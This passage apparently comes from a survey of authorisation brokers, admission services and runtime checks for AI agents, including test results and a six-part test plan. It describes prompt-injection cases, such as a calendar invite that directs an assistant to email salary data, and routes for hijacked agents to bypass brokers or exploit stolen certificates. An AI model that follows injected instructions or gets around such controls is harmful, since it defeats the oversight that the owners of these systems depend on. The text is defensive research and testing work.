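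### Eight conditions at the broker

Before making a change, He and Yu's broker evaluates a predicate with eight parts, all of which must be true:

```
V = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ scopeable
```

| Condition | What must be true | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service signed exactly this certificate | Forging or editing a certificate |
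| Match | The request has the certificate's identifier and nonce, and its operation, target and parameters fit the contract | Using approval for a harmless change to make a harmful one |
| Time | The request arrives within the validity window | Saving an approval for a later occasion |
| Policy | The certificate's policy version is the one in force | Acting under rules that somebody has since replaced |
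| Revocation | The certificate's epoch equals the current epoch | Using an approval after its withdrawal |
| Drift | The target's present state is close enough to the state at admission | Making a change that no longer suits the system |
| Replay | Nobody has used this identifier and nonce before | Making the change twice with one approval |
| Scopeable | The target, or a proxy that every request must pass, can enforce each limit in the contract | Creating a credential wider than the approval |

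The drift condition deals with the gap between check and use, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The broker reads the target's live state, keeps the parts that matter to the contract, and measures their distance from the same parts of the admitted evidence:

```
distance(relevant(E_admit), relevant(S_now)) ≤ ε
```

Someone has to choose the tolerance ε for each kind of contract. With ε set to zero, the prototype refused every request whose target had changed in any way since admission, which came to 4.2 percent of requests in a simulated workload. These changes included edits to a security group's description and tags, which hardly affect whether opening a port is safe. A wider tolerance would let more of these requests through, but might let some through after a change that matters.

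The scopeable condition exists because cloud permissions are often coarser than contracts. AWS can limit a temporary session to adding inbound rules to one security group. Where it can't also limit the port and address range, the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which compares those values with the contract. If no such proxy is available, the broker refuses the request before creating a credential.

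A request also has a field identifying its caller, but none of the eight conditions uses it. Unless the broker authenticates callers separately, anyone who copies a certificate and can reach the broker can get it to make the approved change. The harm is limited because the thief can get only that change, once, within the validity window. But the thief chooses when it happens, and the agent that applied for the certificate can no longer use it.

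### The firewall rule in four versions

Suppose first that nothing changes after admission and the agent sends the request its certificate covers. All eight conditions hold. The broker obtains a temporary session for that security group, the proxy confirms the port and range, and AWS adds the rule. The broker then signs an outcome record containing the result and, if it can read the group's new state, a digest of that state.

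In the second version, an operator discovers a break-in and raises the revocation epoch before the request arrives. The certificate's signature is still good, but its epoch is out of date, so the broker refuses the request. The agent can still apply for a new certificate under the new epoch. To prevent that, the operator has to suspend firewall changes at the admission service, which will then refuse every such proposal. Suspension alone would leave existing certificates valid, so an emergency usually requires both steps.

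In the third version, the epoch is unchanged, but somebody has decommissioned the subnet that the rule was meant to serve. The broker refuses because the live state no longer matches the admitted evidence. If the difference is minor, the broker can instead have the agent apply again.

In the fourth version, a hijacked agent attaches its genuine certificate to a request to open port 22 to the whole internet. The port and range don't match the contract, so the match condition fails. In all three refusals, the broker creates no credential and signs a decision record that names the failed condition.

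The drift check narrows the gap between check and use but doesn't close it. After reading the firewall's state, the broker still has to obtain a credential, which took about 47 milliseconds in the AWS tests, and then make the call. Somebody could change the firewall in the meantime. Cloud providers also take time to propagate changes, so the state the broker reads may already be old. Only the target could close the gap, by rejecting the broker's change if the firewall no longer matches the state the broker read.

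### Using up the certificate first

Replay protection depends on when the broker marks a certificate as used. He and Yu's broker does this before it creates a credential or calls the cloud. If it did so afterwards, an agent could send one certificate to two of the three broker copies in their test deployment at the same moment. Both would find the nonce unused and make the change. A crash just after the change would cause the same problem, because the restarted broker would have no record of having acted.

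Every copy of the broker tries to insert the identifier and nonce into a shared database that accepts each pair only once. A copy whose insertion fails refuses the request.

However, a crash can waste a good certificate. He and Yu give two versions of the rule. In one, the broker may retry if it can prove that it never attempted the change. In the other, the certificate counts as used even if the crash came before the call, and the agent must apply again. The second version is simpler, but for the firewall, the operators would have to sign again.

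If the crash may have happened after the call, the broker queries the service for the outcome, as Zhang's Agent libOS can. To support this, the broker attaches an idempotency token to each call. The token is computed from the identifier and nonce, and it lets the service recognise a repeated request. If the service has no reliable lookup, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent must apply again. The reviewer of the new application should first check whether the original change went through.

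He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. None of the 25 crashes before the call led to a change. In the 25 during or after the call, the broker recorded every outcome correctly and repeated nothing. With only 25 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, by the same calculation that applies to an agent's track record.

### Delay, revocation and injected faults

For the speed tests, He and Yu ran the broker against live AWS services and a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. They measured each configuration 5,000 times, sending one request at a time.

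| Measurement | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change without the broker, median | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Delay added by the broker, median | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Delay added by the broker, 99th percentile | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
| Part of the median spent reading the live state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Part of the median spent obtaining a credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Highest throughput | 820 requests a second | 240 requests a second |

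Cryptography and comparison took less than a third of a millisecond, and reserving the nonce took 3.2 milliseconds. Almost all the remaining time went to waiting for the cloud. The drift check accounts for more than half the delay on AWS, so an operator who wanted more speed would be tempted to drop it. Throughput on AWS peaked because AWS began refusing credential requests, and a faster broker would not remove that limit.

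Elsewhere in the paper, He and Yu give 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining an AWS credential and 195 milliseconds for the total delay. Both figures are about 58 milliseconds higher than those in the table, so they probably come from an earlier set of measurements. Either total is acceptable for occasional firewall changes, but He and Yu rule out control loops that must respond within microseconds.

After an operator raised the epoch, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing all old certificates. The admission prototype distributed a new epoch within 12.4 milliseconds 95 percent of the time, but it passed messages between processes on one workstation. The broker ran in the cloud and checked for a new epoch every five seconds. Its delay is the better guide to a deployment like the one He and Yu tested.

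They also injected nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases of each:

- requests without a valid certificate
- requests that didn't match their certificate
- reused nonces
- old policy versions
- old revocation epochs
- a revocation service that the broker couldn't reach
- malformed certificates
- a subnet that had changed since admission
- forbidden parameters

The broker refused every case, but when the revocation service was unreachable, it began refusing only after its stored epoch had expired. Most of these faults test an equality check or a signature check, so a thousand cases of one kind add little to the first few. The cases do show that each check was present and that failing it led to a refusal.

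### What the broker has to take on trust

He and Yu argue that, under stated assumptions, an agent can change a production system only through a certificate that satisfies all eight conditions. The proof is almost immediate for a certificate that is forged, expired, revoked, already used or mismatched, because each of these defects violates one of the conditions. The difficult case is an agent that bypasses the broker and calls the cloud directly. The proof excludes this by assuming that the agent has no credentials for production changes and that the cloud refuses every caller outside the broker's control.

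On AWS, He and Yu would enforce the second assumption with an organisation-wide rule that denies high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker or a session that the broker has labelled with a certificate's identifier and nonce. On Kubernetes, agents' accounts would lack permission to write to protected resources, and a checkpoint inside the cluster would reject any change without the identifier and nonce of a valid certificate in the broker's ledger. Network isolation would add a second barrier in both cases. An operator can test this by attempting a harmless direct change with every identity the agent could obtain.

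An operator can easily overlook an identity that the agent uses only indirectly. Many companies have a deployment pipeline that automatically applies the settings in a code repository. An agent with permission to edit the repository could therefore change the firewall without any cloud credentials of its own. If the second assumption holds, the cloud will refuse the pipeline's requests too, and someone will have to rebuild the pipeline to go through the broker. He and Yu acknowledge that converting existing systems is complex, and an operator may well make an exception for a pipeline that already works. None of the nine injected faults was a direct call to the cloud, so the tests did not examine the assumptions that the proof depends on most.

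The proof guarantees only that each change has a valid certificate, not that the change is wise, so it holds even if the evidence is false. In practice, safety also depends on honest evidence. Suppose an attacker controls a monitoring service, along with the key it uses to sign its reports, and reports an outage that isn't happening. The digest matches the false report. The validators and the operators find the firewall change reasonable and sign it. The agent then sends the right request with a genuine, current, unused certificate, and the broker opens the port.

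The drift check doesn't help here because it detects changes, not false evidence. The prototype read the firewall's rules directly from AWS, so it might have caught a false report about those rules, but it couldn't check whether there was an outage. In the admission paper, He and Yu list signed false evidence as a remaining risk.

An agent might not need to compromise a monitoring service, because if it can open incident tickets, it can write part of the evidence for its own proposal. Zhang and Zhang's point about earned authority applies here too, so evidence that the agent can produce shouldn't justify the change. An operator could require a reading from a second, independent service before the admission service accepts a report of an outage.

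### A permit that goes with the effect

He and Yu's broker uses up the certificate in one system and then makes the change in another. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, require both to happen in one indivisible step. Their broker prepares a single-use permit for one exact effect. The permit fixes the actor, target, purpose, recipient and current epochs, and the broker checks all of this again when the effect is due. A single transaction then marks the permit as used, accepts the effect and stores a receipt, so a crash leaves either all three or none. If the connection drops before the receipt arrives, the stored copy still shows what happened, and nobody can use the permit to repeat the effect.

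Connecting an admission decision to the broker requires cooperation from the service. Either the effect takes place inside the broker's transaction, or the service redeems the permit itself before acting. Zhu and Wang state that a check followed by a separate outside call doesn't satisfy their requirement. The firewall change in He and Yu therefore doesn't meet it, because their database and AWS can't commit together. An idempotency token helps the broker find out afterwards what happened. This guarantee is weaker, but more existing services can support it.

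Zhu and Wang's permit comes at the end of a longer procedure for resources that an agent acquires. In their example, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The agent orders the correct product at the correct price, but the provider delivers a server with an administrator credential. A certificate for that order could satisfy all eight of He and Yu's conditions, because the problem appears only in what the provider returns. Zhu and Wang prove that no check confined to the transaction's records can decide every such case correctly, because two orders with identical records can return resources with different powers.

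The broker quarantines a new resource, gets its actual permissions from the provider, and makes a second admission decision before the agent can use it. A refund doesn't restore the task's allowance. The old credential still counts against the limit until the provider confirms that nobody can use it.

The reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, across five kinds of resource. It also refused 32 attempts to reuse a permit, and in five simulated crashes around the time of the effect, it did not accept the effect twice. The effects in these tests were only entries in a local record.

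A separate test used real containers, which the broker created and then inspected twice before starting. The tool calls passed through components of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, but a script chose the calls, not a model. Both harmless cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts produced an unauthorised start command. The final step was still not atomic, because the broker marked the permit as used immediately before it sent the start command to Docker, the container software, which keeps its own records.

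### Eligible without power to act

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an admission decision less force. A favourable decision makes an action eligible for execution but gives nobody the power to perform it. Performing it requires a separate execution grant, which the system checks again at the moment of use.

A policy engine can correctly apply the policies it has loaded and still miss one it needed. Suppose the network team and the data-protection office must both approve a firewall change. The network team's policy permits it, and the office's policy forbids it. If the software that selects policies loads only the network team's, the engine will correctly report that the loaded policy permits the change. A current policy version in He and Yu's certificate would show that the loaded policy was up to date, but not that the engine had loaded every policy it needed.

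Wang and colleagues therefore take the list of required policies from a separate source that the selection software can't alter. If a required policy is missing, the action is ineligible, whatever the engine reports about the others. The method can't detect an authority that the list leaves out.

They ran 72 scenarios with two widely used policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which produced 144 records. In 24 of these, the system stopped as expected before the engine ran. Of the other 120, 111 had the expected result, but only six of those were admissions, so the tests cover refusals much better than approvals. A later review found that a payment request could still be admitted with a required field missing. A second implementation, written separately to check the first, had the same defect.

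*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same company, specifies what happens after an action becomes eligible. An "execution release contract" records the decision and its inputs but carries no authority of its own. If the decision is favourable, a separate issuer can check the contract and issue a grant for one action. The grant ends when it is used, is revoked or expires. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation competed with an attempt to use the grant, and every trial ended in a state that the specification allows. Wu and colleagues kept the grants in one computer's memory and used a test effect, so these results don't show how several brokers would agree across a network.

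A separate grant would add fairly little for the firewall change, because He and Yu's certificate also has no effect until the broker checks it again and then creates a real credential. A separate grant is more useful when several departments must each approve a change, because no department's approval can then be mistaken for permission to act. But it adds another component that the operator has to trust and another interval in which the system can change.

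## Testing the architecture and finding what has not been tested

A tester has to attack an admission service and a broker to find out whether they work, and it helps to start from a list of threats. The appendix to Hartman's draft on credential brokers describes eleven (the abstract says ten) and gives the severity, countermeasure and remaining risk for each. The list makes a good checklist, but the draft is not a standard, so passing it doesn't certify a system. The table assigns the threats to a sequence of six tests.

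| Test | Threats from the draft | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and token misuse | Token theft and replay; gaming of the justification field; approver spoofing | Effects caused with a stolen, expired, replayed or widened token, or with a forged approval | Any such effect, or a refusal of a legitimate delegate |
| 2. Paths around the broker | Broker bypass; broker compromise | Changes at the target that match no broker record; secrets left in the broker's memory | One unmatched change or one leftover secret |
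| 3. Revocation during a task | Revocation failure; failing open under pressure | Calls that take effect after the revocation, and the time of the last one | An effect later than the design's stated limit |
| 4. Wrong admissions and wrong refusals | Approval bypass and fatigue; injection into the policy engine | Both error rates, separately for each level of consequence | Either rate above a limit set beforehand; for irreversible actions, any wrong admission |
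| 5. Admission and broker together | Combined permissions of several agents; tampering with the audit log | Harmful changes at the target, whichever component let them through | A harmful change, or a change that nobody can trace to a decision |
| 6. Cost | None | Completed tasks, delay, and human approvals per task | A cost above a limit set beforehand |

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) follows two scoring rules that suit all six tests. The tester judges the outcome by what happened at the target, not by the system's reply or log. A run that crashes, times out or never reaches the attack counts as inconclusive, not as a successful defence. The tester should also run each attack with the defence switched off, because an attack that fails without the defence can't show whether the defence works.

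### Tokens, approvals and side paths

The tester first copies a valid token from a running agent and presents it from a second process with its own identity. The tester also replays a captured request and asks for a child token with broader permissions than its parent. Each attack needs a matching legitimate request that the system should allow. In one of Liu's cases, a delegate has permission to read someone else's note, but a server that checks only ownership wrongly refuses. An attacker who steals both the token and its private key will succeed, so the tester should measure how long that attack keeps working.

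To get a credential from Hartman's broker, an agent sends a signed request that includes a one-sentence justification. The draft forbids the policy component from evaluating this sentence, because a hijacked model could write anything there. A tester can send the same request with many different justifications, and the broker fails the test if its decision changes. The tester should also have someone other than the designated approver try to approve a request. For high-risk requests, the draft requires approvers to use a phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key.

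For the second test, the tester gives the agent access to everything that a careless deployment might expose: a key in an environment variable, another program's settings file, an unexpired credential from an earlier request. The agent then tries to call the service directly, from a shell, through a helper process, or by tunnelling through an address that the network permits. Hartman recommends searching the service's own log for calls that didn't come through the broker. The draft also recommends planting canary credentials, which nobody has a reason to use, so that any use raises an alarm. If the agent uses one and no alarm follows, the monitoring has failed as well.

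A test's result may depend on where the check sits. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads an invitation with a hidden instruction to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A check next to the model can block the email, but a sub-agent that reaches the mail tool by another route bypasses it. A check at the mail service covers both routes, but its only information is a valid token and an external recipient, so it can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. Testers should therefore try each attack from both the main agent and a sub-agent.

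A takeover of the component that dispenses credentials is the only threat the draft rates as critical. That component must erase each long-lived credential from memory as soon as it has minted a temporary one. A tester can check this by searching its memory for a marked key after minting. The key still has to be in memory during minting, and Hartman regards this remaining risk as irreducible.

### Cutting off a busy agent

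Surapani and colleagues sketch a scenario for the third test. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour, revokes the permission after 45 minutes, and the agent tries again at minute 50. The queries before the revocation must succeed and the one at minute 50 must fail. The tester also has to decide in advance what should happen to a query that is still running when the user revokes the permission.

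The tester should run many agents at full speed against several copies of the broker, because one agent making occasional queries is too gentle a test. The tester should also revoke capabilities at random moments and count the effects at the target, including jobs that a service accepted before the revocation and finished afterwards.

The test should also include outages, and Hartman's draft specifies how the broker must behave in each. If the policy or credential component, the vault or the audit log is down, the broker issues nothing. If only the approval service is down, low-risk requests continue and the broker refuses the rest. If the identity service is down, no new session can start, but existing identities remain valid, by default for up to an hour. A tester can switch off one part at a time and compare the broker's behaviour with the draft.

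The draft also has an emergency override that skips the policy check. It takes two people to open, expires after 30 minutes by default, and must still write to the log. The override fails its test if one person can open it alone or if a use is missing from the log. An organisation may also create an undocumented bypass to keep work moving, which the draft calls failing open under pressure. A laboratory test won't reveal such a bypass, so someone has to look for it in the live configuration.

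### A system that refuses everything

The fourth test needs a set of proposals on which people have already agreed the right decisions, including harmful and harmless proposals that closely resemble each other. A system that refuses every proposal passes any test that counts only successful attacks, even though it is useless, while a system that admits everything gets a perfect score for completed work. Surapani and colleagues therefore want testers to measure both wrong admissions and wrong refusals on the same realistic workflows, and observe that studies almost always omit wrong refusals. An overall average isn't enough either, because thousands of correct decisions about file edits could hide one wrong payment.

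Some proposals should contain text designed to confuse the policy engine, such as a resource name with policy code inside it. The draft's countermeasure is to convert every field to a typed value before evaluation and never to build rules by joining strings.

If people approve requests, the tests should cover them too. Hartman suggests "challenge approvals", which are harmless requests that look suspicious, to check whether approvers are paying attention. These can catch someone who approves without reading. A careful reader could still pass this check and misjudge real attacks, so the queue also needs known bad proposals that have no real effect if approved.

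### The whole chain and its price

Testing the admission service and the broker separately doesn't show how they will behave together. Suppose the admission service wrongly refuses 5 percent of good proposals, and the broker later refuses 4 percent of the remainder because the target has changed slightly. Together they refuse 8.8 percent of good proposals. Wrongful admissions are harder to predict, because the broker stops a wrongly admitted proposal only if it fails one of the broker's own checks.

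In the fifth test, the real admission service issues certificates and the real broker uses them. The tester feeds the service false monitoring data, alters the target after a certificate is issued but before it is used, and attempts the same changes without going through the broker. Two agents should also try to split a forbidden act, with one reading a confidential file and the other emailing its contents. Afterwards, someone who took no part in the test should try to trace every change from the target's records back to the decision, the evidence and the person responsible.

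Hartman's threat list has no entry for a broker that delays or blocks too much legitimate work, although this is an obvious reason for an organisation to build a bypass. For the sixth test, the tester runs the same tasks with and without the system, with many requests arriving at once, and compares completion rates, typical delays and the slowest one percent. The delays should include time spent waiting for human approval. By default, the draft's broker refuses a request that needs approval if nobody answers within five minutes, so an agent working overnight could fail every such task. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker could also send many borderline requests to tie up the slower checks, so the tester should measure how long ordinary requests take during such a flood.

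### Eight properties of an MCP runtime

Liu's benchmark covers parts of the first, third, fourth and sixth tests for software that connects agents to MCP tools. It examines eight properties, which Liu calls invariants:

1. A tool's description or other text can't grant authority.
2. A person's approval has no effect without a matching grant.
3. The runtime works out which resource a call will really touch and ignores the caller's own label for it.
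4. Authority belongs to a particular caller.
5. Each call must fit the grant's tool, scope, resource and lifetime.
6. When a program moves data through a managed transfer, the runtime checks both source and destination.
7. Every refusal leaves a record tied to that attempt.
8. Each request has the protocol information it needs, and an approval works once.

Liu ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows on five configurations. HCP is Liu's runtime, which keeps grants, data handles and tasks in one program. The gateway applies the same eight rules as HCP but doesn't use its code or task records.

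| Configuration | Successful attacks, of 18 | Completed workflows, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 | 25 |
| Common connection controls, with an operator who approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| The same controls, with an operator who declines high-risk prompts | 3, plus 1 inconclusive | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway | 0 | 25 |

The third configuration shows safety gained through refusal, since it stopped seven more attacks than the second but lost ten workflows. The perfect scores for HCP and the gateway are less surprising, because Liu built the attacks around the properties that both were designed to enforce. Their matching results show that the rules can work in two architectures, but they aren't independent confirmation, because Liu wrote both systems.

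A more informative experiment removed one check at a time from copies of HCP. In 7 of the 16 variants, the removal did not let any more of the 18 attacks succeed. Six of those seven had defects that were exposed by separate tests aimed at the missing checks. One of the six trusted the caller's label for a resource and allowed an unauthorised read. The seventh variant removed only the audit records. So a runtime can score 18 out of 18 with an important check missing.

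Liu also tested live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. The attacker's text reached a GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attack, with or without a control. DeepSeek achieved the attacker's goal four times without a control. With a control in place, it made ten harmful calls in five sessions, and HCP or the gateway blocked all ten. Even if those calls were independent, the controls' failure rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, by the calculation used for an agent's track record.

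The controls also stopped some legitimate work. On 24 further tasks with no attack, three other models completed 68 of 69 scored sessions without a control, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. The grants came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which are better information than a real operator would have. Across both sets of tasks, the controls refused 241 attempted changes, and Liu classifies 219 of these as substantive departures from the reference solution. But a substantive departure, such as a different meeting title or date, can still satisfy the user, and Liu acknowledges that the classification doesn't identify what the user wanted.

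Tests on real MCP servers showed that checking each call separately can miss a secret leaking through permitted calls. HCP and the gateway both blocked a write to a file outside the grant. But when the script read a secret and pasted its text into a permitted file or web request, both delivered it, as an unprotected system would. Restricting the whole session prevented this but also blocked an unrelated note sent after the secret had been read. Giving the caller an opaque handle instead of the text protected the secret without blocking the unrelated work, provided that the caller didn't already know the text. Every configuration leaked a secret whose label was missing or wrong.

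HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to the median file copy. Its memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 workflows because it never discards old records.

Liu excludes several adversaries that matter to a broker. Liu assumes that the program hosting the agent reports the caller's identity honestly, that the approval channel is genuine, and that each tool's adapter truthfully declares its permissions and the resource it will touch. Nothing isolates an adapter running in HCP's own process, so a malicious one could change HCP's records. Liu doesn't claim that every route to a resource passes through the checks, so the second test in the plan remains to be done. The protection against reused approvals works only within one running process.

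### What an attacker can choose

Suppose a check wrongly accepts some requests. Testing it with randomly generated requests measures how often the generator produces one of them. If it almost never does, the measured failure rate will be near zero, but an attacker who finds one such request can send it repeatedly and succeed every time.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected all 200,000 randomly generated tokens, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that it accepts less than about 0.0015 percent of tokens from that generator. But testing more random tokens would not have revealed that a stolen token works for an attacker who can present the victim's identity, because the generator varied the token and not the caller. Likewise, a test that drew only ordinary amounts would not have found the NaN value that got past an early version of ScopeGate.

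An adaptive test, in which the attacker revises each attempt after a refusal, is more demanding, but its result still applies only to that attacker, with that much knowledge and that many attempts. The published result should state all three, along with how often the attacker succeeded with no defence, and the test of PACE did this well.

Liu's adaptive test shows why the comparison with no control matters. In each case, a model got one chance to rewrite a failed attack. No tested model attempted the attacker's goal in the 209 conclusive cases, even with no control in place. Liu calculates an upper limit of 1.8 percent from this, but that limit applies to how often those models would try the attack, not how often a control would miss it.

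A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried if its premises hold. For a broker, the premises are usually that every call goes through it, that it correctly identifies the caller, and that it correctly determines what the call will do. Adaptive attackers should probably spend most of their effort testing these premises, because testing a comparison that the broker already makes correctly thousands of times adds little.

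### Seven requirements in 89 sources

Surapani and colleagues screened about 180 works on agent authorisation, kept 89, and derived seven requirements from them. They don't claim that the list is complete. They then rated how well each of ten families of mechanism, such as OAuth, capabilities and sandboxing, meets each requirement.

A coverage rating can be complete, substantial, partial or none. It applies only within the mechanism's stated scope, so a sandbox can be rated complete without addressing anything above the level of files and networks. Separate ratings describe the maturity of the evidence, from a design argument to documented use in production, and whether it comes from one agent, one organisation or several.

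| Requirement | Best coverage rating | Evidence behind it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace every call to a chain of verified people and programs | Substantial | Formal analysis of protocols; prototypes within one organisation | Deployed tokens don't identify the human behind the task |
| 2. Delegate explicitly and within limits | Substantial | Deployed protocols; one prototype that derives limits from a task | No shared vocabulary for a task's purpose |
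| 3. Only narrow authority at each step | Complete, for capabilities | A guarantee built into the design; prototypes in one framework each | The guarantee covers formal restrictions, not tasks in plain language |
| 4. Limit what the agent accumulates over many calls | Partial | Data labels tracked within one runtime | No limit on total information use relative to the task |
| 5. End authority when the task ends | Substantial | Deployed token lifetimes; draft specifications | Authority follows the clock, not the task |
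| 6. Check every call independently before it runs | Complete, for sandboxing | AgentDojo and similar tests, one framework each; sandboxes in production | No standard place or protocol for the check |
| 7. Keep a tamper-resistant record that names those responsible | Substantial | Logs under one owner; one ledger prototype | No way to match logs across organisations |

Two of the paper's authors rated all 70 combinations separately, disagreed on nine, and settled those by discussion. A rating of "none" means only that they found nothing in their 89 sources. Many of those sources are preprints without peer review, and Surapani and colleagues accept that someone with a different collection could reach different ratings.

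They name the sixth requirement, runtime enforcement, as a main gap even though it has one of the only two complete ratings. That rating is for sandboxing, which can block a network connection but can't tell an authorised payment from an unauthorised one that uses the same connection. Research prototypes can make that distinction, but most work in only one agent framework. No standard requires every call in every framework to pass such a check, and the studies report wrong refusals and delays inconsistently.

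The other main gap is the fourth requirement, which concerns calls that are harmless separately but together reveal more than the task needs. No family rates above partial on it. Information-flow systems can record which sources contributed to an output, but not how much the output reveals about them. A limit on what calls reveal together would also have to refer to the user's task, and today's tokens carry credentials but no description of the task.

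Surapani and colleagues used the same scale to rate an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative workflow between two organisations. All three received the lowest rating for the third and fourth requirements. They based these ratings on specifications and official documentation, not on tests of running systems.

### What the prototypes' designers tested

The table below covers the prototypes from earlier sections and Liu's two systems. An attempted bypass is an attempt to reach the protected resource without going through the check, as opposed to fooling it. "Not found" means that no such test turned up, though someone may have run one, and a dash indicates no claim either way. The token broker is Dantuluri and Sundi's.

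| Prototype | Live model or scripted requests | Adaptive attacker | Attempted bypass | Revocation under load | Admission error rates | Joint test with a broker | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token broker | Scripted | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| CapSeal | Scripted prompts | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AgentCap | Live | Not found | Not found | Not found | Attack success and lost tasks | Policy engine with its gateway | Not found |
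| DelegateGuard | Both | Not found | Not found | Not found | Planted mistakes in the first grant | Adapter with its monitor | Not found |
| ScopeGate | Both | 40 rounds | Not found | Not found | 29 bad calls refused, 10 good ones allowed | Not found | Not found |
| TACIT | Live | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Airlock | Live, for speed only | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
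| PORTICO | Live | Not found | Not found | Not found | Lost tasks only | Not found | Not found |
| Parakhin's call budgets | Simulated | Not found | Not found | In simulation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Agent libOS | Scripted crashes | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Metere's server admission | Model-written and scripted | Not found | Not found | Not found | Forgeries only | Not found | Not found |
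| Taneja and Weber's gate | Live | Not found | Not found | Not found | 92 of 100 checked labels correct | Classifier with its gate | Not found |
| PACE | Live | Up to 50 attempts per target | Not found | Not found | Attack success and lost tasks | Decision and enforcement in one system | Not found |
| He and Yu's admission service | Prepared proposals | Not found | Not found | Not found | 0.4% unsafe admissions | Not found | Not found |
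| He and Yu's broker | Scripted | Not found | Not found | Delay only | Not found | Ready-made certificates | Not found |
| Wu and colleagues' grants | Scripted | Not found | Not found | Races on one machine | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Zhu and Wang's permits | Scripted | Not found | Not found | Not found | 40 unsafe cases refused, 20 harmless ones accepted | Admission with its permits | Not found |
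| HCP and gateway | Both | One revision, but no model attempted the attack | Test network only | Not found | No errors in 43 scripted cases | Ready-made grants | Not found |

The bypass column is nearly empty. Liu's 151 probes found no open connection to the outside, but they tested the network around the experiment, not the runtimes. The designers have mostly attacked the check itself and assumed there were no other routes. That assumption is reasonable for a prototype, but an operator can't simply adopt it, because whether it holds depends on the operator's own accounts and network.

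Revocation has been studied more, but each study covered only part of it. He and Yu measured how long a revocation took to reach their broker, Wu and colleagues tested what happened when a grant was revoked and used at the same time on one computer, and Parakhin simulated fast agents. I found no test that revoked the authority of many live agents while they worked at full speed.

Several prototypes test a decision and its enforcement together, but in each one the same team built both parts to fit each other. He and Yu provide the clearest example of a separate admission service and broker, but they tested each component alone. So nobody has measured how often bad proposals pass through the whole chain into a real system, or how often good ones fail to reach it.

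No outside group appears to have repeated any of the results. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's lack of authorisation, but that confirms the problem, not their solution. Their code is unreleased, so an outside group would have to rebuild the broker before repeating the tests. The closest to an outside check is Liu's test of ChainCaps, another group's system that limits where an agent may send data after reading a sensitive source. Liu ran ChainCaps unmodified on prescribed calls, and it stopped correctly labelled secrets from leaking but also blocked legitimate work, including a copy to a permitted private file. Liu didn't repeat ChainCaps' published evaluation.
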